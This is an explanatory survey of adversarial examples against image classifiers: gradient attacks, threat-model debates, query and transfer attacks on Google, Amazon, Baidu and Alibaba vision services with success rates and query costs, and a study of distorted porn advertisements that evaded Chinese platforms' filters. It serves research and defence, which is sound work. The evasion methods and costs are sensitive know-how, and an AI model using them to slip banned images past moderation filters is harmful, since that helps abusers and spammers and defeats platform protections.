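# Adversarial examples against deployed image recognition services, and classifiers for attackers without a perturbation budget

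## What an adversarial example is, and why a small-change budget leaves out real attackers

An adversarial example is an input chosen so that a machine learning model gets it wrong even though people read it correctly. Most of the well-known ones are images, such as a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon. Websites use image classifiers to decide which uploads to block, traffic authorities use them to read licence plates, and phone apps use them to describe pictures to their users. Some people gain when these services misread an image, so their mistakes are a security problem.

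*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a lecture on the state of the field, dates the discovery of adversarial examples for neural networks to 2013, when groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy reported them at about the same time. Szegedy's group showed that a change too faint for a person to notice could make a good classifier mislabel a photograph. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) expected the literature to pass 8,000 papers by 2024. In most of this work, as in the early experiment, the attacker starts from an ordinary image and may change each pixel only slightly, but someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter has no such limit.

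### From pixel values to a label

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers: one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel, from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps in between, and ends with one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

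$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the label is the class with the highest probability. An attacker can therefore win by pushing the right score down or by pushing some other score up.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss $L(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the true class. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also uses this loss for its attacks. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation can also compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the image's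 150,528 pixel values. These sensitivities make up the gradient $\nabla_x L$. An attacker who has the gradient keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

### The perturbation budget and gradient attacks

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. In the standard one the attacker receives an image $x$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$, whose size may not exceed a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Within that limit the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most:

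$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y).$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Raising a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both norms, while moving every value in the image by 8 gives an L-infinity norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 3,100.

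The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into an iterated attack. They take a small step of size $\alpha$, compute the gradient again at the new image, and repeat:

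$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Clipping keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255. Their step size was 1 on that scale, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten for a budget of 8.

They ran both attacks against the Inception v3 network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Even with the smallest budget, 2 in 255, the one-step attack halved the share of images the network labelled correctly. Raising the budget to about 32 added little, and beyond that the noise began to make the images hard for people to recognize too. The iterated attacks made finer changes and caused more errors.

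An iterated attack could still miss an image within the budget that would raise the model's loss much more. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by running one such attack, projected gradient descent, from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though an isolated worse image may exist. Researchers therefore often use projected gradient descent or a similar attack to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

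Nobody has settled how large $\epsilon$ should be. *VoteAlign* (November 2026), which covers detecting attacks against the image model CLIP, allows changes of up to 3/255. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), participants judged 11% of pairs of original and altered photographs to be different at a budget of 4/255 and 39% at 8/255, so changes at the larger budget are often visible. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six US election security experts set the imperceptible level for ballots at 16/255 by majority vote. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the permitted region around an image "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

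### Why changes of 8 in 255 add up

The simplest classifier shows where the damage comes from. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the products, $s = w^\top x + b$; a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. A perturbation shifts the score by $w^\top \delta$. Suppose the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the terms then pull in one direction, and the score falls by

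$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \, m \, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average absolute weight. With $n = 150{,}528$, $m = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$ the fall is about 4.7, although no value has moved by more than 8 steps in 255. A classifier that began at a score of 2.5, which the usual logistic formula converts to a 92% probability for the right class, ends at about −2.2, or 10%.

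Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than under attack. The shift an attacker can cause also grows with the number of values in the image, because the limit applies to each value separately. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with the same average weight and budget, would allow a shift of only 0.025. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits, using a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack. Their budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits.

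They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are too close to linear. That claim has held up less well. A network built from common components is made of linear pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an original image and its one-step adversarial version usually sit on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. So the sum above explains how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it is only a rough guide to what a deep network does with them. The bends also help to explain why recomputing the gradient after every step helps the attack.

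### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights and compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, and must either build images on a substitute model or work from the target's outputs. Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" loosely, both for attackers who know the training data or see the probabilities and for those who see only the final label. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the whole defence except for secrets that are easy to replace, just as cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything but the key. A defence that survives such an attacker will also survive one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true.

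An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack needs a particular one, $y_{\text{target}}$, and its iterated form steps down the loss for that class:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y_{\text{target}}))\big).$$

Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class that the network rated least likely, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce dull errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Whether an attacker needs a targeted attack depends on their goal. An intruder at a door with face recognition needs one, because the system has to take them for somebody on the access list. Someone posting a banned photograph can succeed with any label that the filter allows.

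### Removing the budget

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the wider case a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that people can label clearly, $o(x)$ the label that people give, and $f(x)$ the model's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$A_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : f(x) \neq o(x)\}.$$

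No original image appears in this definition. The small-budget definition does contain one, an image $x'$ from a test set $\mathcal{T}$ that the model gets right:

$$A_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \exists x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The small-budget set $A_p$ is a subset of the unrestricted set $A_u$. Song and colleagues intended $\mathcal{O}$ to contain realistic-looking images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) widened it to any image with a recognisable class, however odd the image looks. The wider definition suits content filters better, because a crude collage can carry banned material just as well as a photograph can.

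Attacks without a small-change budget take more work to evaluate because a person has to look at each attack image. Under a small budget, the researcher can copy the label from the original image, and a computer can do the whole evaluation. Song and colleagues used the majority vote of five paid workers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest on such images and requires the judges to be unanimous.

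### Which attackers have to stay within a budget

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, then tried to match each kind to a real product or service that somebody would want to attack.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
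| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person can detect | No compelling case |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any change that keeps its content | Pirates streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware, objectionable posts |
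| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Their argument depends on the empty cell in the top row. The pirate's viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping, a thick border or a film of a television screen. A harasser who posts intimate pictures of someone needs the person to stay recognisable and cares little about the rest of the image. Subtlety would help some attackers by giving them deniability or delaying detection, but if a subtle change fails, they can make an obvious one or start from another image.

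Gilmer and colleagues then challenged the scenarios that other papers used to justify small changes. The standard example is a stop sign with faint alterations that a self-driving car misreads. A vandal who knows nothing about machine learning could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car's designers have to plan for a missing sign anyway. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines gains little from a license plate that only software misreads, because a reading error sends the photograph to a human reviewer. Fake mud, or a spray meant to overexpose the plate in photographs, would also keep the reviewer from reading it.

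The usual norms are also a poor measure of whether a change is invisible, which is the stated aim. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. Ordinary images that a classifier gets wrong are already adversarial examples, and an attacker can submit them unaltered. Gilmer and colleagues call this a test set attack. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they increase errors on ordinary images. Goodfellow, a co-author of their paper, disagreed on this point in it. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models.

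They also ran a small experiment on the best defence then available for handwritten digits, by Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its budget of 0.3 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. When they altered only background pixels, by any amount, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Without access to the weights, they drew lines across the digit at random angles and got an error after a median of six tries.

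In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to the model's input, and would not be limited to such changes if they could. They found much cruder attacks more likely and just as hard to stop. Still, the systems were not trivial to break. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so a service that cuts users off after several suspicious inputs makes an attack considerably harder.

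### The case for keeping the small budget

Defenders of the budget mostly concede that it is unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited" but still recommend it as a first test. They write that a classifier that is not robust to small changes is almost certainly not robust to realistic attacks either, though passing the test does not show that it would withstand them. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, likewise describes robustness to small changes as "necessary but not sufficient".

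For an unrestricted attacker with full control of the pixels, a model with a small-budget adversarial example also has an unrestricted one, because $A_p$ lies inside $A_u$ by definition. The inference is weaker for the people in the table above. A spammer who cannot compute gradients, or a visitor who can only stand in front of a camera, may be unable to produce the image. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the standard threat model excludes things that real attackers do and assumes control over the input that many lack, but they defend it as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses.

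The better argument for the small-change budget, made by both Mangal and colleagues and Goodfellow in his lecture, is that it is precise. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down a formal rule for when two images mean the same thing. A second neural network could act as judge, but then the attacker can try to fool the judge and the classifier together. A norm avoids this problem because it needs no judge. Goodfellow describes the budget as a way of copying labels to nearby images that nobody has labelled. On this view, the budget $\epsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the true class, whether or not people can see the difference. He calls the result a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. He had hoped that whatever solved the toy game would also work outside it. By 2018 he judged the outcome disappointing, because the best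 defences came from training directly on the small-budget measure and failed beyond it.

A small-budget test can show that a classifier is not robust, but passing it is little evidence of protection against the attacks in most rows of the table. For example, Brown and colleagues note that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against small rotations.

### Who gains, and what an operator loses

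The people who gain from fooling these services are mostly ordinary wrongdoers, such as pirates, spammers, harassers, trolls, and advertisers who want to get past an ad blocker. Carlini and colleagues note that the often-cited attacker of self-driving cars may have little financial motive. Two kinds of error harm the operator of a service. A missed detection leaves a prohibited picture online or lets the wrong person in. A false alarm blocks an innocent user or adds to the queue for human review, and it can be the worse mistake. For example, losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one advertisement through.

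Filters also produce many false alarms because most uploads are legitimate. Suppose a filter handles a million images, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It stops 900 prohibited images and blocks 9,990 legitimate ones. Making the filter stricter, so that fewer attacks succeed, blocks even more legitimate images.

The same arithmetic bears on whether a robust model is worth having. If a share $q$ of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, a defended model beats an undefended one only when

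$$q \times (\text{accuracy gained under attack}) > (1 - q) \times (\text{accuracy lost on ordinary images}).$$

Goodfellow puts the break-even point for adversarial logit pairing, a defence used on ImageNet, at about 7.1% of inputs. The calculation uses the defence's accuracy under one particular attack within a small budget, so a stronger attack, or one outside the budget, could raise the break-even point.

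## Attacks on commercial image recognition services whose models are hidden

Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and similar services sell image recognition over the internet. A customer sends a picture and gets back a list of labels, usually with a confidence score for each. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, so an attacker cannot compute the gradient that the attacks in the previous section need.

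An attacker can work around a hidden model in two ways. In a query attack, the attacker sends the service many slightly different versions of an image and uses the answers to improve it step by step. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image using a surrogate model, one the attacker holds, and then sends the finished image to the service. Query attacks are more dependable, but they cost money and involve many similar images, which an operator can monitor for. A transfer attack can take a single request, but the attacker doesn't know beforehand whether it will work.

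### Estimating a gradient from the answers

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time and record how the score moves. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and trying each one in both directions takes 536,406 queries for a single step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once instead. They draw a random pattern $u$ and send two images, one with a tiny multiple of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. If the added version scores higher for the class they want, the pattern points roughly uphill. With $m$ such pairs, the estimate is

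$$g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P(y \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i,$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the service returns for the wanted class $y$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change (they used 0.001). For so small a change, each difference is close to $2\sigma \, u_i^\top \nabla_x P$, so each pair measures the slope in one random direction. Weighting the patterns by these slopes and averaging gives the true gradient in expectation.

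Ilyas and colleagues used 50 images per step, in 25 pairs. This gives a crude estimate of the gradient's 268,203 components, but the steps only have to increase the objective on average. The rest of the attack is projected gradient descent, with a fresh estimate $g$ replacing the real gradient at every step.

### Coping with partial scores

Few services return a probability for every class. In 2018 Google Cloud Vision gave scores for at most ten labels, and Google Photos gave labels without scores. This is a problem for targeted attacks. An attacker who wants a picture of skiers to be labeled "dog" has no score to increase, because the service doesn't return that label.

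Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting with a photograph of a dog and gradually changing it into the photograph of the skiers. In each round they bring the image as close to the skiers as they can while "dog" stays on the list, then use estimated gradients to raise the "dog" score so that the next round can bring the image closer. They stop when the image is within the perturbation budget around the skiing photograph and "dog" is still the top label.

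When the service returns no scores, the attacker can estimate one by adding random noise to the current image 50 times and recording how high the target label ranks each time. An image that keeps the label under noise is probably well inside the class rather than near its edge. The attacker then uses the average ranking in place of the missing probability, which requires many more queries.

They tested all three versions on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 out of 255. They chose a target class at random for each image and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave that label. The costs below are based on the price they quote for Clarifai's nudity detector, which was at least $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance.

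| What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Limits on request rates slow these attacks. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the limits for Microsoft's Azure Face as 20 requests a minute on the free tier and 10 a second by default for paying customers. At the paid rate, 11,550 queries take about 19 minutes and 2.7 million take just over three days. On the free tier, 2.7 million queries would take three months.

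Ilyas and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, doubling the budget to 0.1. The altered picture still looked like skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They call this the first targeted attack on that service. The paper doesn't report how many queries it took; the counts in the table are only for the ImageNet network. They demonstrated the attack on only one image, and its labels still included "snow", "winter" and "ice", so a filter set to block snow scenes would still have caught it.

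### Why an image built on one model can fool another

The linear classifier from the previous section helps to explain transfer. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has weights $w$ and the hidden target has weights $w'$. The attacker changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score, and the target's score falls by

$$\epsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(w_i)\, w'_i.$$

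If all the target's weights have the same magnitude $m$, and the two models agree on the sign of a share $a$ of their $n$ weights, the target's score falls by $\epsilon \, m \, n \, (2a - 1)$. With the earlier figures, the fall is 4.7 if all the signs agree and 0.94 if 60% do. A fall of 0.94 is far more than the 0.012 expected from random noise, but not enough to overturn a score of 2.5. The attacker can use a larger budget or find a surrogate that agrees with the target more often. In practice, transfer attacks need larger changes than white-box attacks.

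Models trained on similar photographs pick up many of the same visual features, so their classifications should often agree. However, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that networks with similar accuracy can draw very different boundaries between classes. An attack that follows one surrogate's gradient too closely exploits quirks of that surrogate, which the paper compares to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too exactly and does badly on new ones. Features in a network's middle layers tend to be more general than its final class scores, and attacks that disrupt the middle layers transfer better than those aimed at the last layer.

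Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. Many changes to an image can move it away from the right label, but far fewer move it to one particular wrong label, and the surrogate has to represent that wrong class much as the hidden model does. Ilyas and colleagues cite an early attack on Clarifai by Yanpei Liu and three co-authors, who built their images on several ImageNet networks at once and found that only 18% of the targeted ones worked.

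Other early attackers trained the surrogate on the target's outputs. Nicolas Papernot's group did this against prediction services from Google and Amazon. Those services let customers train a model on their own data, and the group had used small datasets such as handwritten digits. Google Cloud Vision is harder to imitate because it is already trained on a large dataset that outsiders cannot see.

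### What counts as fooling a service

An ImageNet network picks one of 1,000 classes, so anyone can check whether it is wrong. A commercial service returns several, often overlapping, labels from a much larger vocabulary. For a photograph of a baseball, Amazon Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but a test based only on the top label would record an error. For a handwritten zero, Rekognition returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", which are correct but don't include the digit.

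In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) went through each service's answers to unaltered photographs and listed by hand every label that fitted each of their classes. They then ignored labels below a confidence threshold. This was 50% for Google and Amazon, but 10% for Alibaba and Baidu because those two gave low scores to many of their answers. An attacked image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label for its true class remained above the threshold. It counted as matched if the service returned a label for the wrong class that the surrogate model had chosen. An image could be matched without being misclassified, because a service could return labels for both classes.

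The more labels count as acceptable, the weaker an attack looks. The authors admit that their lists include some broad labels, such as "sports" for baseball. The results also depend on their threshold, because a content filter that acts on any label above 10% would be harder to get past than one that requires 50%.

### The 2022 test of four services

Mao and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large systematic study of transfer attacks on commercial services. They tested object recognition on Alibaba Cloud, Baidu Cloud, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision, and gender classification on all but Google, which did not offer it. The object set had 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes, and the gender set had 100 male and 100 female faces. They attacked each set of 200 images in 180 ways, which gave 36,000 attacked images per task.

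Most of the 180 settings combined one of nine attack algorithms with a ResNet surrogate of one of three depths. The surrogates were either pretrained on all of ImageNet or not, and were trained on plain images, randomly rotated and recoloured images, or adversarial images. The remaining settings used Inception or VGG surrogates. The researchers trained their object surrogates on only about 5,000 images to imitate an attacker with limited resources. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.1 (about 26 out of 255), and they acknowledge that it left some noticeable noise.

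The table gives averages over all the ResNet settings, which is roughly what an attacker who chose a setting at random could expect.

| Service | Objects: misclassified | Objects: matched | Women labelled male | Men labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
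| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Most attacks therefore failed. The services' ranking also changes from column to column. Alibaba had the lowest misclassification rate for objects but nearly the highest matching rate. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers, because the results depend on ten classes, hand-made lists of labels and a different threshold for each pair of services. They found that the services had similar accuracy on unaltered photographs, so accuracy alone does not predict how well a service withstands attack.

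The choice of algorithm had the largest effect of any factor an attacker could control. A regression compared each algorithm with a baseline attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image. The fast gradient sign method raised misclassification of objects by 7.3 percentage points over this baseline, and a single step towards the least likely class raised it by 7.8. Projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, raised it by only 0.3. Three algorithms that search for the smallest change able to fool the surrogate did about 5 points worse than the baseline. They are strong white-box attacks, but they stop as soon as they fool the surrogate, so the change may be too small to fool a different model. The fast gradient sign method also raised misclassification of gender the most, by 7 to 9 points over the baseline.

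An attacker can combine these gains. In a separate regression for VGG surrogates, the fast gradient sign method added 20 points, and using the 16-layer network added nearly 8 more than using the 11-layer one. Adding the estimated effects gives misclassification rates of about 45% at Google, 42% at Baidu, 30% at Alibaba and 29% at Amazon. The regression treats the effects as independent, but these totals support the study's conclusion that transfer attacks do poorly on average and can still be made fairly reliable. An attacker can also start with images that the surrogate misclassifies before any change, which transferred more often than the rest.

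### Laboratory findings that did not carry over

Mao and colleagues found that some rules for choosing a surrogate fail on real services. The rules came from earlier experiments in which researchers attacked one laboratory model with images built on another. For object recognition, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well, and the 16-layer VGG network beat both the shallower and the deeper ones, contrary to the rule that simpler surrogates are better. No architecture had a general lead on the services, although the earlier experiments had suggested that images built on VGG networks transfer to every model while those built on other architectures mostly do not.

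A third rule from laboratory work was that higher confidence helps transfer. Some attacks let the attacker set this confidence as a fixed margin by which the wrong class must beat the next one in the network's raw scores. A larger margin didn't clearly help on Amazon and Alibaba. Raw scores are a poor measure because multiplying all of them by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any label. The margin between the two classes' softmax probabilities predicted transfer much better.

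Single-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones to the commercial services, as they had in the laboratory. Laboratory work had also concluded that targeted attacks almost never transfer, whereas the matching rates in the table are all above zero. But Mao and colleagues used whatever wrong label the surrogate gave as the target. An attacker who needs a specific label has a harder task, so these rates are weak evidence of how often, for example, an intruder could pass for a particular person.

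Misclassification depended on the size of the change mainly as measured by the L2 norm. The L2 norm's correlation with misclassification was above 0.8, while the L-infinity norm's was at most 0.41 and almost disappeared once the authors controlled for the link between the two norms. To check this, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full 0.1, without using gradients. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per image and kept the first that fooled the surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%, well above the averages for real attacks. Some of the weakness in this study may therefore come from the services' ordinary difficulty with noisy images, and have little to do with an attacker knowing where a model is vulnerable.

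The study also casts doubt on the idea that transfer depends only on how similar two models are. Pretraining made the surrogates about five percentage points more accurate, and so presumably more like the services. For objects, it raised the matching rate by 2 points but lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8. If similarity were a single quantity, the two rates should have moved together. For gender, pretraining improved both rates. Mao and colleagues conclude that attackers have to find a good surrogate by trial and error.

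### Twenty-three newer attacks under equal conditions

The algorithms in that study were already old by 2022. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks published from 2018 onwards. They gave every attack a perturbation budget of 16/255 and counted any wrong label as a success. They tested the attacks against undefended networks and 11 defences, among which they counted Google Cloud Vision.

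They sort the attacks by what each one changes in the basic iterated method. Some carry over part of the gradient from earlier steps, so that the attack is less likely to get stuck on a peculiarity of the surrogate. Some resize, shift or otherwise alter the image before computing each gradient, so that the result does not depend on one exact view. Others disrupt the surrogate's middle layers instead of its final scores, or make the surrogate smoother by changing its training or its components. Attacks in the last group train a generator, a separate network that produces a perturbation for any image in one pass.

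Part of the progress reported in this field came from unequal tests. Researchers had often tested newer methods with gradients averaged over several altered copies of the image, but older methods with only one copy. When all methods used the same number of copies, random resizing and padding, a 2019 method and the earliest of its group, beat all its successors. In one comparison, a later method that adds noise scored 68.6% with 20 copies, while resizing and padding scored 65.4% with one. With 20 copies, resizing and padding reached 76.5%.

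On Google Cloud Vision, plain projected gradient descent changed the top label for 55% of images. Four of the five generators reached 80% to 94%, and the remaining attacks fell between 59% and 79%. Each figure comes from 100 images, so the margin of error is nearly 10 points, and most of the differences within the middle group could be due to chance. The generators' lead over the plain attack is too large to be explained by chance. Their patterns are also the most visible, as ten graduate students confirmed by comparing pairs of images. One generator's perturbations look so alike that the test networks labelled almost every image "harp".

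The two studies measured success against Google's service differently. Zhao and colleagues count any change in the top label as a success for the attacker, even a switch from "baseball" to "sports", whereas Mao and colleagues would accept both labels as correct. The studies also used different surrogates and photographs. The difference between 23% in one study and 55% or more in the other therefore doesn't show that Google's service had become weaker.

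The other ten defences varied widely in effectiveness. Three that alter the image before classification, for example by reducing its colour depth, hardly helped, and every attack still succeeded on at least 77% of images. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, held up much better. One such network mislabelled 22% to 26% of attacked images under almost every attack, but it also mislabelled 22% of unaltered images, so most attacks added few errors. The exception, an attack whose surrogate had also been adversarially trained, succeeded 62% of the time. Attack success against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator, ranged from 13% to 69% depending on the attack. A defence's result against one transfer attack therefore does not reliably predict its result against another.

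### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Commercial services change without notice, so the figures for 2018 and 2022 describe the services only as they were then. Newer tests, most of them small, show that the weakness remains. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used an Inception v3 surrogate to test 60 images on Baidu's service, and measured how often the correct label lost first place and how often it dropped out of the top five. *DP-TRAE* (2025) combines transfer with queries and pushed the original labels out of Baidu's top three for 92% of 50 images. For many of those images, the transferred change succeeded before the attack had used up its queries. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports lower confidence in the correct class on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, sometimes down to zero. This is a weaker result than a wrong label unless the score drops below the customer's threshold.

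Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, tested transfer attacks on the labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. They report each service's accuracy after an attack and on unaltered photographs, where it was only 47% to 81% by their scoring. The accuracy after an attack would by itself overstate the attack's effect, because the services or the scoring produce some errors anyway.

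Attackers also have better surrogates now. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, and reports success rates of 84% on Baidu's image search, 53% on Google's, and about 70% on the shopping sites Taobao and JD. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial images made using CLIP models also fool commercial multimodal assistants. However, *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), which tests image moderation services, cites evidence that attacks can transfer much less well when the surrogate and target differ in data source, architecture and balance of classes, as they usually do in practice. Its own tests use simple alterations that need no surrogate.

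Query attacks have improved the most. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the top label. It chooses a first pattern based on the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image, which requires no queries. It then reverses the direction of change for one group of pixels at a time and keeps a reversal if a smaller change can now alter the label. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the better of the attack's two versions succeeded on all test images at Google and Imagga, another labelling company, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. Doubling the budget raised the success rates at Baidu and Tencent to 99% and 97%.

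Twenty queries cost a few cents and can be made within one minute on a free allowance. This number is not comparable with the 2.7 million from 2018, because Liu and colleagues accepted any wrong label, while Ilyas and colleagues needed a particular one. The attack also needed fewer queries to fool the services than to fool a standard ResNet-50, on which its success rate was only 55% within 50 queries. One likely reason is that a service's labels overlap, so a small change can move a near-synonym into first place. That would not help someone get a banned picture past a filter unless every label that triggers the filter disappeared.

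## Images that criminals used to evade content filters

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pictures that offenders had posted. They collected advertisements from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese social media sites that prohibit pornography. The advertisers combined explicit pictures with contact details for porn apps, video sellers or gambling sites, and distorted the pictures so that content filters would miss them.

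From March to July 2018, the researchers' software repeatedly checked the newest posts in Tieba's 63 busiest forums to save images before the site deleted them. On Weibo, it collected images from the comments under popular accounts' posts. Malèna, a program the researchers wrote to detect evasive advertisements, found 4,353 of them among the 4,042,698 images collected, or about one in 930.

Yuan and colleagues linked these images into campaigns when they shared contact details or a picture, and the three largest campaigns account for 56% of the total. In the largest, 1,238 of the 1,325 images are variants of a single picture. The percentages below therefore reflect the habits of a handful of advertisers. In a small check on Twitter, they found six such images among 80,000 from popular tweets, about a fourteenth of the rate on the Chinese sites. They attribute the difference to China's stricter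 censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

### Distortion that leaves a usable advertisement

| Visible distortion | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combine several distortions, and 816 combine at least three. Anyone looking at the images can see the tampering.

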